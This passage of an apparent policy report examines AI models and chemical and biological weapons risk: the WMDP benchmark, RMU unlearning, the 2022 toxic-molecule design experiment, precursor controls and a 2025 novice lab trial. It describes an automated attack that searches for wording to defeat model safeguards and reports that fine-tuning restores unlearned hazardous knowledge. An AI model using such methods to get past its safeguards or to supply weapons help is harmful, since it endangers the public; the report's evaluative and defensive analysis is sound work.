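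3. Choose a list of random numbers, **u**, scale it to length one and multiply it by a constant, c. The result, c**u**, is a meaningless target that stays the same throughout.
4. Run the forget set through the changing copy and take its activations, h, at one fairly early layer. The forget loss is the average of ‖h − c**u**‖², the squared distance between those activations and the target.
5. Run the retain set through both copies. The retain loss is the average of ‖h − h₀‖², where h₀ stands for the activations of the frozen copy.
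6. Adjust the weights in three neighbouring layers to reduce a single total, the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. Repeat this a few hundred times.

The number α controls how strongly the method protects other knowledge. Li and colleagues set it to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B after searching for settings that lowered the WMDP score without damaging that other knowledge.

The team adopted the random target after trying a different one. The Center for AI Safety's launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, presented an earlier version of the test, with 4,157 questions, and an earlier method called CUT, which pushed the activations in a direction that was supposed to represent a novice. Further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered. CUT had worked because it made the activations much larger, and the later layers could not process them properly. RMU therefore disrupts the model's processing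 when a hazardous subject comes up, rather than deleting individual facts.

Li and colleagues tried RMU on three open-weight models. The table gives the models' scores in per cent before and after RMU. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam in school, university and professional subjects. The table also includes GPT-4, a leading closed model at the time, without RMU for comparison.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | WMDP chemistry | MMLU |
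|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 64.7 | 83.4 |

Raw scores overstate what a model knows because some correct answers are guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that simple assumption, Zephyr-7B knew about 52% of the biology answers before RMU and about 8% after.

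The older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B did much worse than RMU. The one that reduced the biology score furthest left it at 43.8%, and it also cut the model's score on a ten-point test of conversational ability from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU reduced the conversation score only to 7.10.

Although the overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, scores in some subjects fell sharply. Zephyr-7B's virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the same as random guessing, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. These subjects are the closest to the hazardous material, but the exam covers them at an introductory level. The model's college biology score fell by only about five points.

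### Why chemistry stayed in

Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry. They thought the chemistry questions were useful for measuring a hazard, but were unsure that removing the knowledge would reduce the danger enough to justify the harm to the model's general abilities. Their caution is understandable given the damage to virology. Nearly a third of the chemistry questions are on general knowledge about the substances and their properties, so a method as blunt as RMU could easily remove ordinary chemistry too.

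It is harder to see why the same caution did not apply to cyber. Li and colleagues wrote that most cybersecurity knowledge serves both attack and defence, and that biology was probably the domain best suited to unlearning. Vaccine developers have little use for some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, whereas network defenders need to know how intruders work.

"The WMDP Benchmark" proposes managed access, in which a provider would offer the unlearned model to the public and the complete one to vetted users such as virologists and security professionals. The provider would have to confirm who its customers were and what they intended, which is difficult. An open-weight developer could do something similar by publishing the unlearned version and keeping the original on its own servers, but this helps only if people can't restore the removed knowledge.

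### Whether unlearning lasts

The launch post claimed that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "altogether", but in the paper Li and colleagues suggested that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes only three layers.

To test whether the unlearned knowledge could be recovered, the researchers trained simple programs called probes to read the right answers from the model's internal activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. The researchers also ran an automated attack that searches for wording to defeat a model's safeguards. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. They tried this attack on only one prompt from each domain, so the result is encouraging but limited.

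However, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored an unlearned model's performance on the cyber questions. They had designed RMU for closed models, whose providers can apply it last, before giving customers access. They wrote that malicious users could "trivially" reintroduce the missing information into models with public weights. The later research that Tse and colleagues cite supports this view.

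Unlearning may still stop a casual user who downloads an open-weight model and runs it unchanged, but it gives little protection once someone has retrained the model. A low WMDP score therefore applies only to the model as published, and the developer needs other evidence that the knowledge will stay out.

### Multiple choice and practical ability

A high score is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues pointed out that a model may know many separate facts without being able to combine them into the steps that lead to a weapon. Their questions also don't measure whether a model would explain those facts clearly to a user in the middle of a project.

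Cybersecurity offers the clearest comparison because testers can give the same model a quiz and a practical exercise. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers both kinds of test on four open-weight models, conducted before Meta released one of them, the Code World Model (CWM). The practical exercises were Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions, and 10 practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. Each model had ten attempts.

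| Model | WMDP cyber score | Cybench puzzles solved, of 40 | Practice machines fully broken into, of 10 | Average share of steps completed on those machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 0 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 0 | 53.7% |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 | 0 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 0 | 41.9% |

The model with the best quiz score solved the fewest puzzles, and the lowest scorer solved the most. None of the four models took over any of the practice machines, even though the testers described the weaknesses in advance and supplied the answer to any step a model could not complete.

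The quiz had some value, since the two models that scored highest on it also completed more of the steps on the practice machines. Meta gave the models only simple tools and did not retrain them to remove their reluctance, which may have held gpt-oss-120b back, because it sometimes offered general advice instead of acting. The zeros in the table show that a model can answer nearly 70% of the cyber questions correctly and still be poor at breaking into computers, but the three comparison models date from 2025, so their results can't be used to judge newer systems.

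A more basic weakness of multiple choice is that the options can give the answer away. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports a check in which three models saw only the four options for each biology question. All three chose the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions, or nearly 32%. With independent random guesses, all three would have been right on about 20. The researchers set those 405 questions aside and kept the other 868 as a more robust version of the test.

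The 405 questions are not necessarily all bad. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example whose four options are foam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Without seeing the question, a model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might use real knowledge to work out that the question is about recycling. The 405 include an unknown mix of questions answered in these two ways.

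Some models may also have memorised the material. Li and colleagues took many of the biology questions from freely available papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a correct answer may show recall more than understanding. The questions themselves have been public since March 2024, so newer models may have seen them during training. *Deep Ignorance* used Llama 3.3 as one of its three models partly because that model's training data reportedly ends before that date.

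**Overlap with ordinary science.** *SciHazard* (2026), a newer safety benchmark, criticises WMDP in a comparison table for testing only the recall of hazardous knowledge. Its example of a WMDP question asks at what concentration long exposure to phosgene becomes dangerous. A poisoner might want to know that, but so would a safety officer at a plastics factory that uses the gas.

Viral vectors are central to gene therapy, but Li and colleagues included them in WMDP because they thought the general public would gain little from knowing about them. A medical student or a patient considering gene therapy might well disagree. Li and colleagues also wrote that a low-skilled person could readily use ordinary online searches to find most of the material on reconstructing viruses and expanding access. They meant this to reassure readers about publishing the questions. But it also means that a model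 that answers them may add little to what a search engine offers, so a high score is weak evidence of marginal risk.

### How developers use WMDP now

Li and colleagues suggested that a high score could trigger closer examination, for example by biosecurity experts. This made sense when models varied widely, but capable models now score so similarly on the biology questions that almost any capable general model would qualify for examination. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on these questions in early 2024. Nearly two years later, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reported about 82% for one of Amazon's cheaper models and 84% for an earlier, larger one.

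Developers still use WMDP because it is free, quick to run and familiar. Amazon treated it as a measure of recall and added studies of whether its model helped people. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, listed WMDP among the benchmarks in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section for the results. Meta placed the biology and chemistry questions in the public tier of its tests, below private tests that more closely resemble weapons work.

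Meta justified publishing CWM on the basis of marginal risk, meaning the danger it would add beyond that of existing open-weight models. CWM performed at or below the level of other open-weight models on these tests, so the company judged that releasing it would not meaningfully add to the danger.

The benchmark's role has shrunk, most recently in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the American company's first open-weight model. The biology chapter relies on harder, specialist-written tests of laboratory problem-solving and on a small trial with human participants. WMDP appears only in the chemistry chapter, where open-weight models' scores still range from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection AI cautions there that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons.

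Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Reflection AI followed the original procedure, in which the tester records which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, without letting it work through the problem first. Meta let its models write out an answer at length. A model that reasons well could score differently under the two procedures, even though its knowledge is the same.

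Researchers have found the biology questions more useful for checking whether a developer has kept material out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* uses them to compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Capable models normally score high, so an unusually low score is a sign that the filter worked, provided the score stays low when someone retrains the model.

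## Chemical weapons: the 2022 molecule-design experiment

The WMDP questions measure a model's knowledge of existing weapons and methods. In 2021, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, tested whether AI could design new poisons. It altered the software it used to look for medicines, and in less than six hours the software generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as likely to be deadly. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the result in March 2022, and it became one of the best-known warnings about AI and chemical weapons. The company never made any of the molecules on the list.

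### How the software came to design poisons

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on new science that might affect the weapons treaties. It invited the company to talk about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's scientists had spent decades trying to avoid toxicity in their molecules and had never thought about misuse.

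Their program, MegaSyn, proposes molecular structures and is not a language model. Other models predict how each molecule would behave in the body, based on measurements of known compounds. Normally a molecule gains points for a predicted useful effect and loses points for predicted toxicity, and the program then proposes more molecules like the high scorers. For the conference, the scientists added points for predicted toxicity instead of subtracting them.

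The list included the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data, according to the company's chief executive, Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides that reprints part of the journal article. Many of the other molecules were new, and the software predicted that they would be more toxic than the known agents. The scientists had steered the search towards compounds like VX, so finding VX is less surprising than some retellings suggest.

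The company ran MegaSyn on its own server and did not release it, but the program is similar to open-source software that anyone can download. The reporting rules in the 2023 executive order would almost certainly not have applied to MegaSyn, because their lower threshold covered only models trained on biological sequences.

### What the predictions are worth

VX was a useful check because chemists already knew it was lethal, but the new molecules had no such check. A program that searches for extreme scores will also find the molecules whose toxicity the models overestimate most, especially when those molecules differ from the compounds the models were trained on.

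A screening program that makes few mistakes can still produce a list that is mostly wrong if the molecules it is looking for are rare. Suppose a program screens 100,000 possible sweeteners, of which 100 would really taste sweet. It correctly selects 90 of those, but it also wrongly selects 2% of the rest, or nearly 2,000. Only about 4% of the molecules on its list would then taste sweet. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for the 40,000 molecules in the 2022 experiment, since finding out would mean making and testing poisons.

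To use a toxic substance as a weapon, someone also has to be able to make it, keep it from breaking down, and deliver it to the victims. The company did not check whether anyone could make the new molecules or whether they would work as weapons. So its experiment showed that a small firm could quickly turn a design tool to a harmful purpose, but not that anyone was closer to a usable weapon.

### The objections and the company's reply

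Chemists who worked with similar software were not surprised that it could be reversed. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that almost anyone in the field could do it in a few hours, but thought the result would very probably never threaten anyone. He gave several reasons:

- No model could reliably judge whether a new molecule was practical and affordable to make. Plenty of promising medicines fail for that reason, or because they behave unexpectedly in the body.
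- Weapon designers care about physical properties as well as toxicity, and may prefer a less lethal substance that is easier to handle.
- Attackers have little use for new nerve agents, because the old ones are lethal enough. A new one that worked in the same way would also respond to the same antidotes.
- Regulation would burden honest researchers without stopping a government or a well-funded group.

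Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* similarly argued that manufacturing constraints would hinder a poisoner. Raw materials, stability and factory capacity are also among the reasons AI has not produced many new miracle drugs, according to the essay. It criticised the doomsday headlines and noted that research on soldiers exposed to mustard gas led to early cancer treatments.

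In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins, the company's chief executive, accepted much of this. He called the work very preliminary and said that finding VX had been enough to validate it, so the team stopped there. He worried that another company without the same scruples might carry on, because the industry expects firms to prove that their AI works by making the molecules it suggests. After publication, people emailed to ask for the list of molecules, and the company refused.

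The critics were right that the experiment revealed no immediate danger, and their point about old weapons is especially strong. But if attackers would rather use a known agent, the concern shifts to AI that helps them make it, such as a language model that answers troubleshooting questions. Von Csefalvay's first reason has weakened since 2022, because software for planning how to make a molecule has improved. He conceded that attackers would want an agent they could make without monitored ingredients, though he thought the models of the time didn't help with that.

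His argument about regulation is less convincing. It may be true of governments, which have their own chemists, but controls that can't stop a government can still stop a small group.

The experiment also raised the question of whether to publish it at all. Spiez Laboratory reviewed the article before the authors submitted it, and the journal's editors and reviewers then removed details that the authors had thought safe to include. Those cuts addressed what Bostrom called data hazards, but they could do little about the attention hazard, because the article's purpose was to announce that designing toxic molecules this way was possible. Ekins later asked in his slides whether the work should have been done.

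Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the team behind the experiment briefed the White House science office. Ekins also lists talks to arms-control bodies and a phone call from the FBI. He recommends more ethics training, keeping a person in charge of automated work, and offering models through an API, which rules out an open-weight release. He had some doubts about going further because he worried that people might use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

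### Four stages, and what the law controls

Hazardous knowledge in chemistry falls into four broad stages. Most of it has a legitimate counterpart, and existing controls are much stronger at some stages than at others.

| Stage | What could be hazardous | Ordinary work that overlaps with it | Main existing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing or inventing a toxic substance | Testing the safety of medicines and pesticides | Few, beyond the ban on weapons themselves |
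| Acquisition | Obtaining controlled ingredients | Buying supplies for a laboratory or factory | Export licences, supplier checks, the convention's schedules |
| Production | Making and purifying the substance | Much of academic and industrial chemistry | Declarations by factories, inspections |
| Use | Storing and releasing it | Planning for leaks and accidents | Criminal law, policing, emergency services |

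The 2022 experiment belongs entirely to the first stage, where controls are fewest and no inspector checks what a drug company does on its computers.

Acquisition gets much more attention. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention list finished agents and important precursors, the ingredients used to make them. Many precursors have everyday uses in products such as inks, cosmetics and pesticides, so governments cannot simply ban them and instead require companies to declare certain activities and get permission for certain sales. The Australia Group, an informal group of more than 40 governments that first met in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, keeps a common list of precursors and equipment that need an export licence. The exporter's government can ask who the buyer is and refuse the licence.

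Such lists have to name particular chemicals or families of chemicals, because a customs officer cannot check how someone intends to use a shipment. This makes the lists slow to adapt. The convention's members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, a year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. The general-purpose criterion also covers unlisted agents, but a supplier who checks an order against the list may have no reason to stop it.

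AI could make this gap matter more by suggesting ways to make a known agent from unlisted ingredients. It could also help officials find those ingredients first and decide which to watch.

Like the screening of DNA orders, precursor controls work just as well when the model runs on someone's own computer. A government worried about open-weight models and chemical weapons can therefore improve these controls without taking a position on openness. But they are not a complete substitute for restricting models, because the convention's inspections mainly concern industrial quantities. A small group needs much less, so it falls to suppliers and the police to notice one.

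### Whether chemistry belongs on the list

There is a good case for leaving chemical weapons out of restrictions on AI models, first because chemical attacks kill far fewer people than a pandemic can. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that, according to US intelligence, a chemical attack on the Damascus suburb of Eastern Ghouta killed more than 1,000 people before Syria agreed in 2013 to give up its chemical weapons. The attack was attributed to the Syrian government, which denied responsibility. That toll is high for a modern chemical attack, but the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed more than ten thousand times as many people. Even if an attack like the one on Eastern Ghouta were a hundred times as likely as a pandemic on that scale, it would account for less than a hundredth of the expected deaths.

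The knowledge is also old. German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s, and historians and arms-control specialists have written about them for decades. Finally, chemistry is hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Drug developers have to predict toxicity to avoid it, and a model with no information about poisons would be of little use to a factory safety officer or a hospital treating someone who has swallowed pesticide. Li and colleagues had this loss of useful knowledge in mind when they chose not to remove chemistry from their models.

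The best argument for including chemistry is that people outside governments have used these weapons. Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and attacked the Tokyo subway the following year. The Islamic State made mustard agent and used it in Iraq and Syria. Biological terrorism has no comparable record of attacks, so concern about it rests much more on what might happen.

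Aum's history also suggests where a model might matter. The cult had trained chemists and built its own plant, but the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure and its method of release was crude, which kept the death toll down. An expert adviser could have helped with problems like these, and a good language model might be able to play that role. The cult would still have needed money, a site and ingredients, which are out of reach for most would-be attackers. And many of the attacks in Syria used chlorine, an industrial chemical that a government can use with little need for a language model.

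On balance, chemistry deserves lighter and narrower restrictions than biology. They should cover help with making and using known chemical agents. General knowledge of toxicity is useful, and so widely available that removing it would achieve little. The case for keeping a model's weights private is also weaker for chemistry, because the worst plausible outcome is much less severe.

### One category for two kinds of weapon

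AI companies often group chemical and biological weapons together. The treaties banning them overlap, and a company may use the same specialists and filters for both. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones.

In biology, CB-2 covers a much worse threat than CB-1, because a novel pathogen might spread in ways that existing vaccines could not stop. But if von Csefalvay is right, a novel nerve agent might be no more useful to an attacker than an old one. CB-1 would then be the threshold that matters for chemistry, and the 2022 experiment, which focused on novel molecules, would be a poor guide to the main chemical risk.

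Meta uses almost the same names for different levels. Its CB1 covers medium-impact chemical and biological weapons used by people with low or moderate skill, while its CB2 covers only high-impact biological weapons used by highly skilled people. Limiting CB2 to biology seems sensible, since the most extreme harm comes from biological weapons. But Meta's tests for the joint category are also nearly all about biology, so a reassuring result is little evidence of safety in chemistry.

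Reflection AI at least assessed the two separately before it released Beam. It put Beam through four tests of biological knowledge, several practical computer tasks, a test of refusals and a small trial with people. Its chemistry chapter reports a single test, the 408 WMDP questions:

| Model | Score on WMDP chemistry | Estimated share of answers known, after allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 78.2% | 71% |
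| GLM-5.2 | 77.5% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.0% | 69% |
| Beam | 62.4% | 50% |

The last column corrects for guessing as before. Beam scored slightly lower than GPT-4 had in 2024, but the best open-weight models scored well above that level.

Reflection AI rated Beam's chemical risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially help attackers more than comparable open-weight models do. The scores offer limited support for that comparison. The company also concluded that Beam's chemical knowledge remains at the level of general, public science, which a multiple-choice test cannot establish. Besides the test, Reflection AI relied on outside testing and real-world obstacles. Still, chemistry has a much narrower range of tests than biology, and the joint category makes this easy to overlook.

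### What the chemical weapons inspectors recommend

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, has also begun to study AI. In October 2024 one of its officials, Hong Li, warned that widely available language models might make it easier for terrorists or rogue states to find instructions for chemical weapons, according to Defense News' *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024). The OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat the same month, and a working group of experts followed in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

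The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that AI is already speeding up several parts of chemistry, including toxicity prediction and retrosynthesis, in which software looks for practical ways to make a molecule by working backwards from it to possible ingredients. The report says that people could misuse such tools to design or modify toxic chemicals with less time and expertise. It does not estimate the size of this effect, so it supports Ekins' general concern but does not settle the argument about uplift.

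The group was particularly interested in automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that a scientist may have ordered remotely. These laboratories are still found mainly in advanced research centres, but they are becoming easier to buy. If they reduce the need for practical skill, they could remove one of the obstacles that critics pointed to in 2022. They could also make a weapons programme harder to recognise, because inspectors look for signs such as specialised staff and equipment.

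Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, summarise its 16 recommendations. Several concern the OPCW's own work, such as using AI to find anomalies in the declarations that countries submit. Others deal directly with misuse:

- keep an inventory of companies that sell software for planning chemical synthesis, and approach first those that do not verify their customers;
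- work with governments on warning signs of misuse, including suspicious questions to an AI system and unusual patterns of synthesis;
- use AI to look for new routes to chemical threats, including routes that start from ingredients outside the schedules.

Like the 2022 experiment, the last of these means deliberately using software to find out how a weapon might be made. The difference is that the OPCW could use the results to warn suppliers and governments, though it would also have to keep them secure.

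None of the recommendations includes limits on publishing model weights. The first two depend on a company being able to check its customers or see their questions, so they would do little about someone who plans a synthesis at home with an open-weight model. That person would still have to buy ingredients and equipment, or order the work from a laboratory, and somebody else might notice the purchase or the order.

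## Biological weapons: does a model help a novice?

Governments and AI companies usually rank biological weapons first among the dangers of AI models, mainly because a contagious virus, unlike a poison, multiplies.

Biological work is also getting cheaper. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, cites automated laboratories and falling prices for making and reading DNA, and concludes that abilities once limited to state programmes are spreading. It says the need for laboratories, trained people, equipment and suppliers is still an obstacle, but a weaker one than before.

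Defence remains slow, as the wait for Covid-19 vaccines showed. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, concluded after a workshop that most of the technology for a strong biological defence exists, but that nobody has combined it into a single system. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a commentary on work by the American research organisation RAND, finds that defenders' only clear advantage is that they have more money and can work in the open, while an attacker has to hide.

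*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the models behind these worries also speed up the design of vaccines, diagnostic tests and antitoxins. A government that held back every biological capability would therefore weaken its own protection.

In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, describes the many steps in a biological attack. Someone must first want to carry one out, then obtain materials, design, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. A model could offer knowledge at any of these stages, or even encouragement at the start. Nobody can safely test the whole process, so researchers test harmless parts of it. The best evidence is about the laboratory work in the middle.

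### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, 153 volunteers with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to do some of the work of reconstructing a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Most were undergraduates from around Boston, and half studied a biological subject. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

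The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, including search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but not language models. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to a group. After that, the volunteers received only safety training and had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

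This is a fair comparison for measuring uplift, because the control group kept the tools people already had. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the funders. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The volunteers had five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing the virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, and the main outcome, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three. In the group with models, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

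Those percentages stand for four people and five people. The numbers were far lower than anyone had expected:

| | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' planning assumption | 18.8%, or about 14 people | 40.4%, or about 31 people |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0%, or about 9 people | 27.0%, or about 21 people |
| Result | 6.6%, or 5 people | 5.2%, or 4 people |

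Each finisher adds about 1.3 percentage points to a group's completion rate. If two more people in the model group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, and the models would have appeared to help. The model group's rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

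Hong and colleagues calculated how likely the trial was to detect a real effect, given how few people in the internet group finished. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

Forecasters expected about 21 people in the model group to finish, but only four did, a gap too wide to attribute to chance. Under the trial's conditions, the models of mid-2025 did not make ordinary beginners competent at this work in eight weeks. But the forecasters had also expected models to raise the completion rate from 12% to 27%, and the trial cannot exclude a relative effect of that size, because a ratio of 2.25 lies inside the interval.

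### What the other measurements add

Because so few people finished the tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five in one statistical model, which allowed for some tasks being harder and some people being more able. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 beginners would manage a task with the internet alone, the best guess is that about 28 would manage it with a language model as well, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52.

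The statistical model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This is suggestive, but the researchers chose the analysis after they knew how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to single tasks under the conditions of this trial, not to what an AI model could add to a whole project.

The clearest sign that the model helped was in growing cells. In the model group, 53 of 77 people succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (51 of 64 against 40 of 64), but excluding the others weakens the random assignment that made the groups comparable.

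The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of these steps, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group succeeded. This may matter because a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and a person who has reached a late step is closer to finishing.

The models performed poorly on DNA assembly, often suggesting the wrong sequences or reagents. The model group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right materials.

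Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Other features made the work harder, including a ban on studying at home or asking anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly as models improve and people get better at using them.

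### Why test scores point the other way

Written tests suggest that models are much more useful than this. Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure whether models could help with practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as a failed experiment. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory protocols. The test covers practical troubleshooting in much more depth than WMDP's biology questions, and developers now use it before releasing models. Meta, for example, included it among the private tests for its open-weight Code World Model.

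The volunteers in the 2025 trial could use o3, which had outscored nearly all the specialists on a written test. It made no visible difference to how many beginners finished.

One reason is that experts wrote the test questions. An expert describing a failed experiment already knows which details matter, and identifying them is much of the work of diagnosing the problem. A beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Beginners are also worse at spotting a bad answer, so even a model that is right most of the time can lead them to spend days on the wrong approach.

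A ranking against experts can also mislead. If the average expert gets only a quarter of the questions right, a model can beat almost all the experts and still get most of the questions wrong.

A test gives credit for each correct answer, but someone growing a virus needs every step to work. If a project has ten steps and a well-advised beginner has a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of completing all ten on the first attempt is only about 35%. The volunteers could try again, but each failed attempt used up some of their eight weeks.

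How people used the models may have mattered too. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to the models, though a photograph is often the easiest way to show what a dish of cells looks like. But heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so more prompting was not enough by itself. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, the people with models thought they were less useful than they had in the second week, while the people without them had become more convinced that models would have helped.

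Hong and colleagues accept that the tests may overstate how much a model helps an untrained person, and that the trial may understate how much it helps a beginner who uses it well. The trial included no trained biologists. The tests are probably a better guide to how much a model could help such people, who can ask a precise question and recognise a wrong answer.

A decision based on tests can go well beyond the laboratory evidence. Anthropic added stricter weapons safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution, because the model's results in the company's evaluations were improving. The trial also included Opus 4, with the classifiers off. Its results don't show that the precaution was foolish, since nobody had them at the time and the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

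The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) is more alarming and cites controlled trials as evidence that models significantly help people with modest scientific backgrounds. Hong and colleagues point out that most published studies with human participants tested whether people could find information or write a plan. Language models are best at those tasks. A better plan helps an attacker, but the Boston volunteers often could not carry theirs out.

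### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that models can help much often point to tacit knowledge, which is skill learnt through practice that is hard to put into words. A learner driver can read that the clutch engages partway up and still stall the car, because finding the exact point takes practice. Biologists have many such skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. If weapons work depends on skills like these, a novice can't acquire them just by reading a chatbot's answers.

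Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, an essay for RAND. They argue that success in a technical project depends on elements that a language model can describe, and give the example of a Norwegian extremist who did complicated chemical work to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about a difficult virology task, and report that the models gave accurate guidance. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and that safety assessments are falsely reassuring when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

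Their evidence shows only that models can give good instructions. In the 2025 trial, beginners mostly failed even with access to good models. The bomber is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and his project was chemical. Aum Shinrikyo had far greater resources than he did, but failed to make working biological weapons.

But the trial also raises problems for the argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier. More than half of the volunteers without models managed to grow cells, apparently with the help of videos, although this was expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor at the bench. Most people failed at assembling DNA, where the models made mistakes about which sequences and materials to use. That information can be written down, so better models could correct such mistakes without anyone acquiring a new manual skill. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems,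 built for biology, that make considerably fewer errors in analysing sequences.

The need for hands-on practice probably still protects against complete beginners, but the trial is weak evidence that it will continue to. Repeating the trial with current models would be far more informative than more argument about the old ones.

Another reason for reassurance is that biological attacks are extremely rare, even though many people already have the relevant skill. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people with the skill to use such a weapon do not necessarily want to.

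This is reassuring about biologists, but less so about everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use a biological weapon if they could. Among 100,000 people with the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.1. If models gave the same skill to 50 million people, it would be 50. Attacks may therefore have been rare so far because few people are able to carry one out, and a more capable model could change that.

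### Open-weight models and biology

The trial used closed models, but its result is also relevant to open-weight models, because the volunteers used the models without classifiers, as anyone who downloads a model can. If the 2026 estimates of the lag are right, open-weight models reached a similar level of general capability three to eight months later. The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much an open-weight model could help a beginner in the first half of 2026, and a less reliable guide to how much one could help now.

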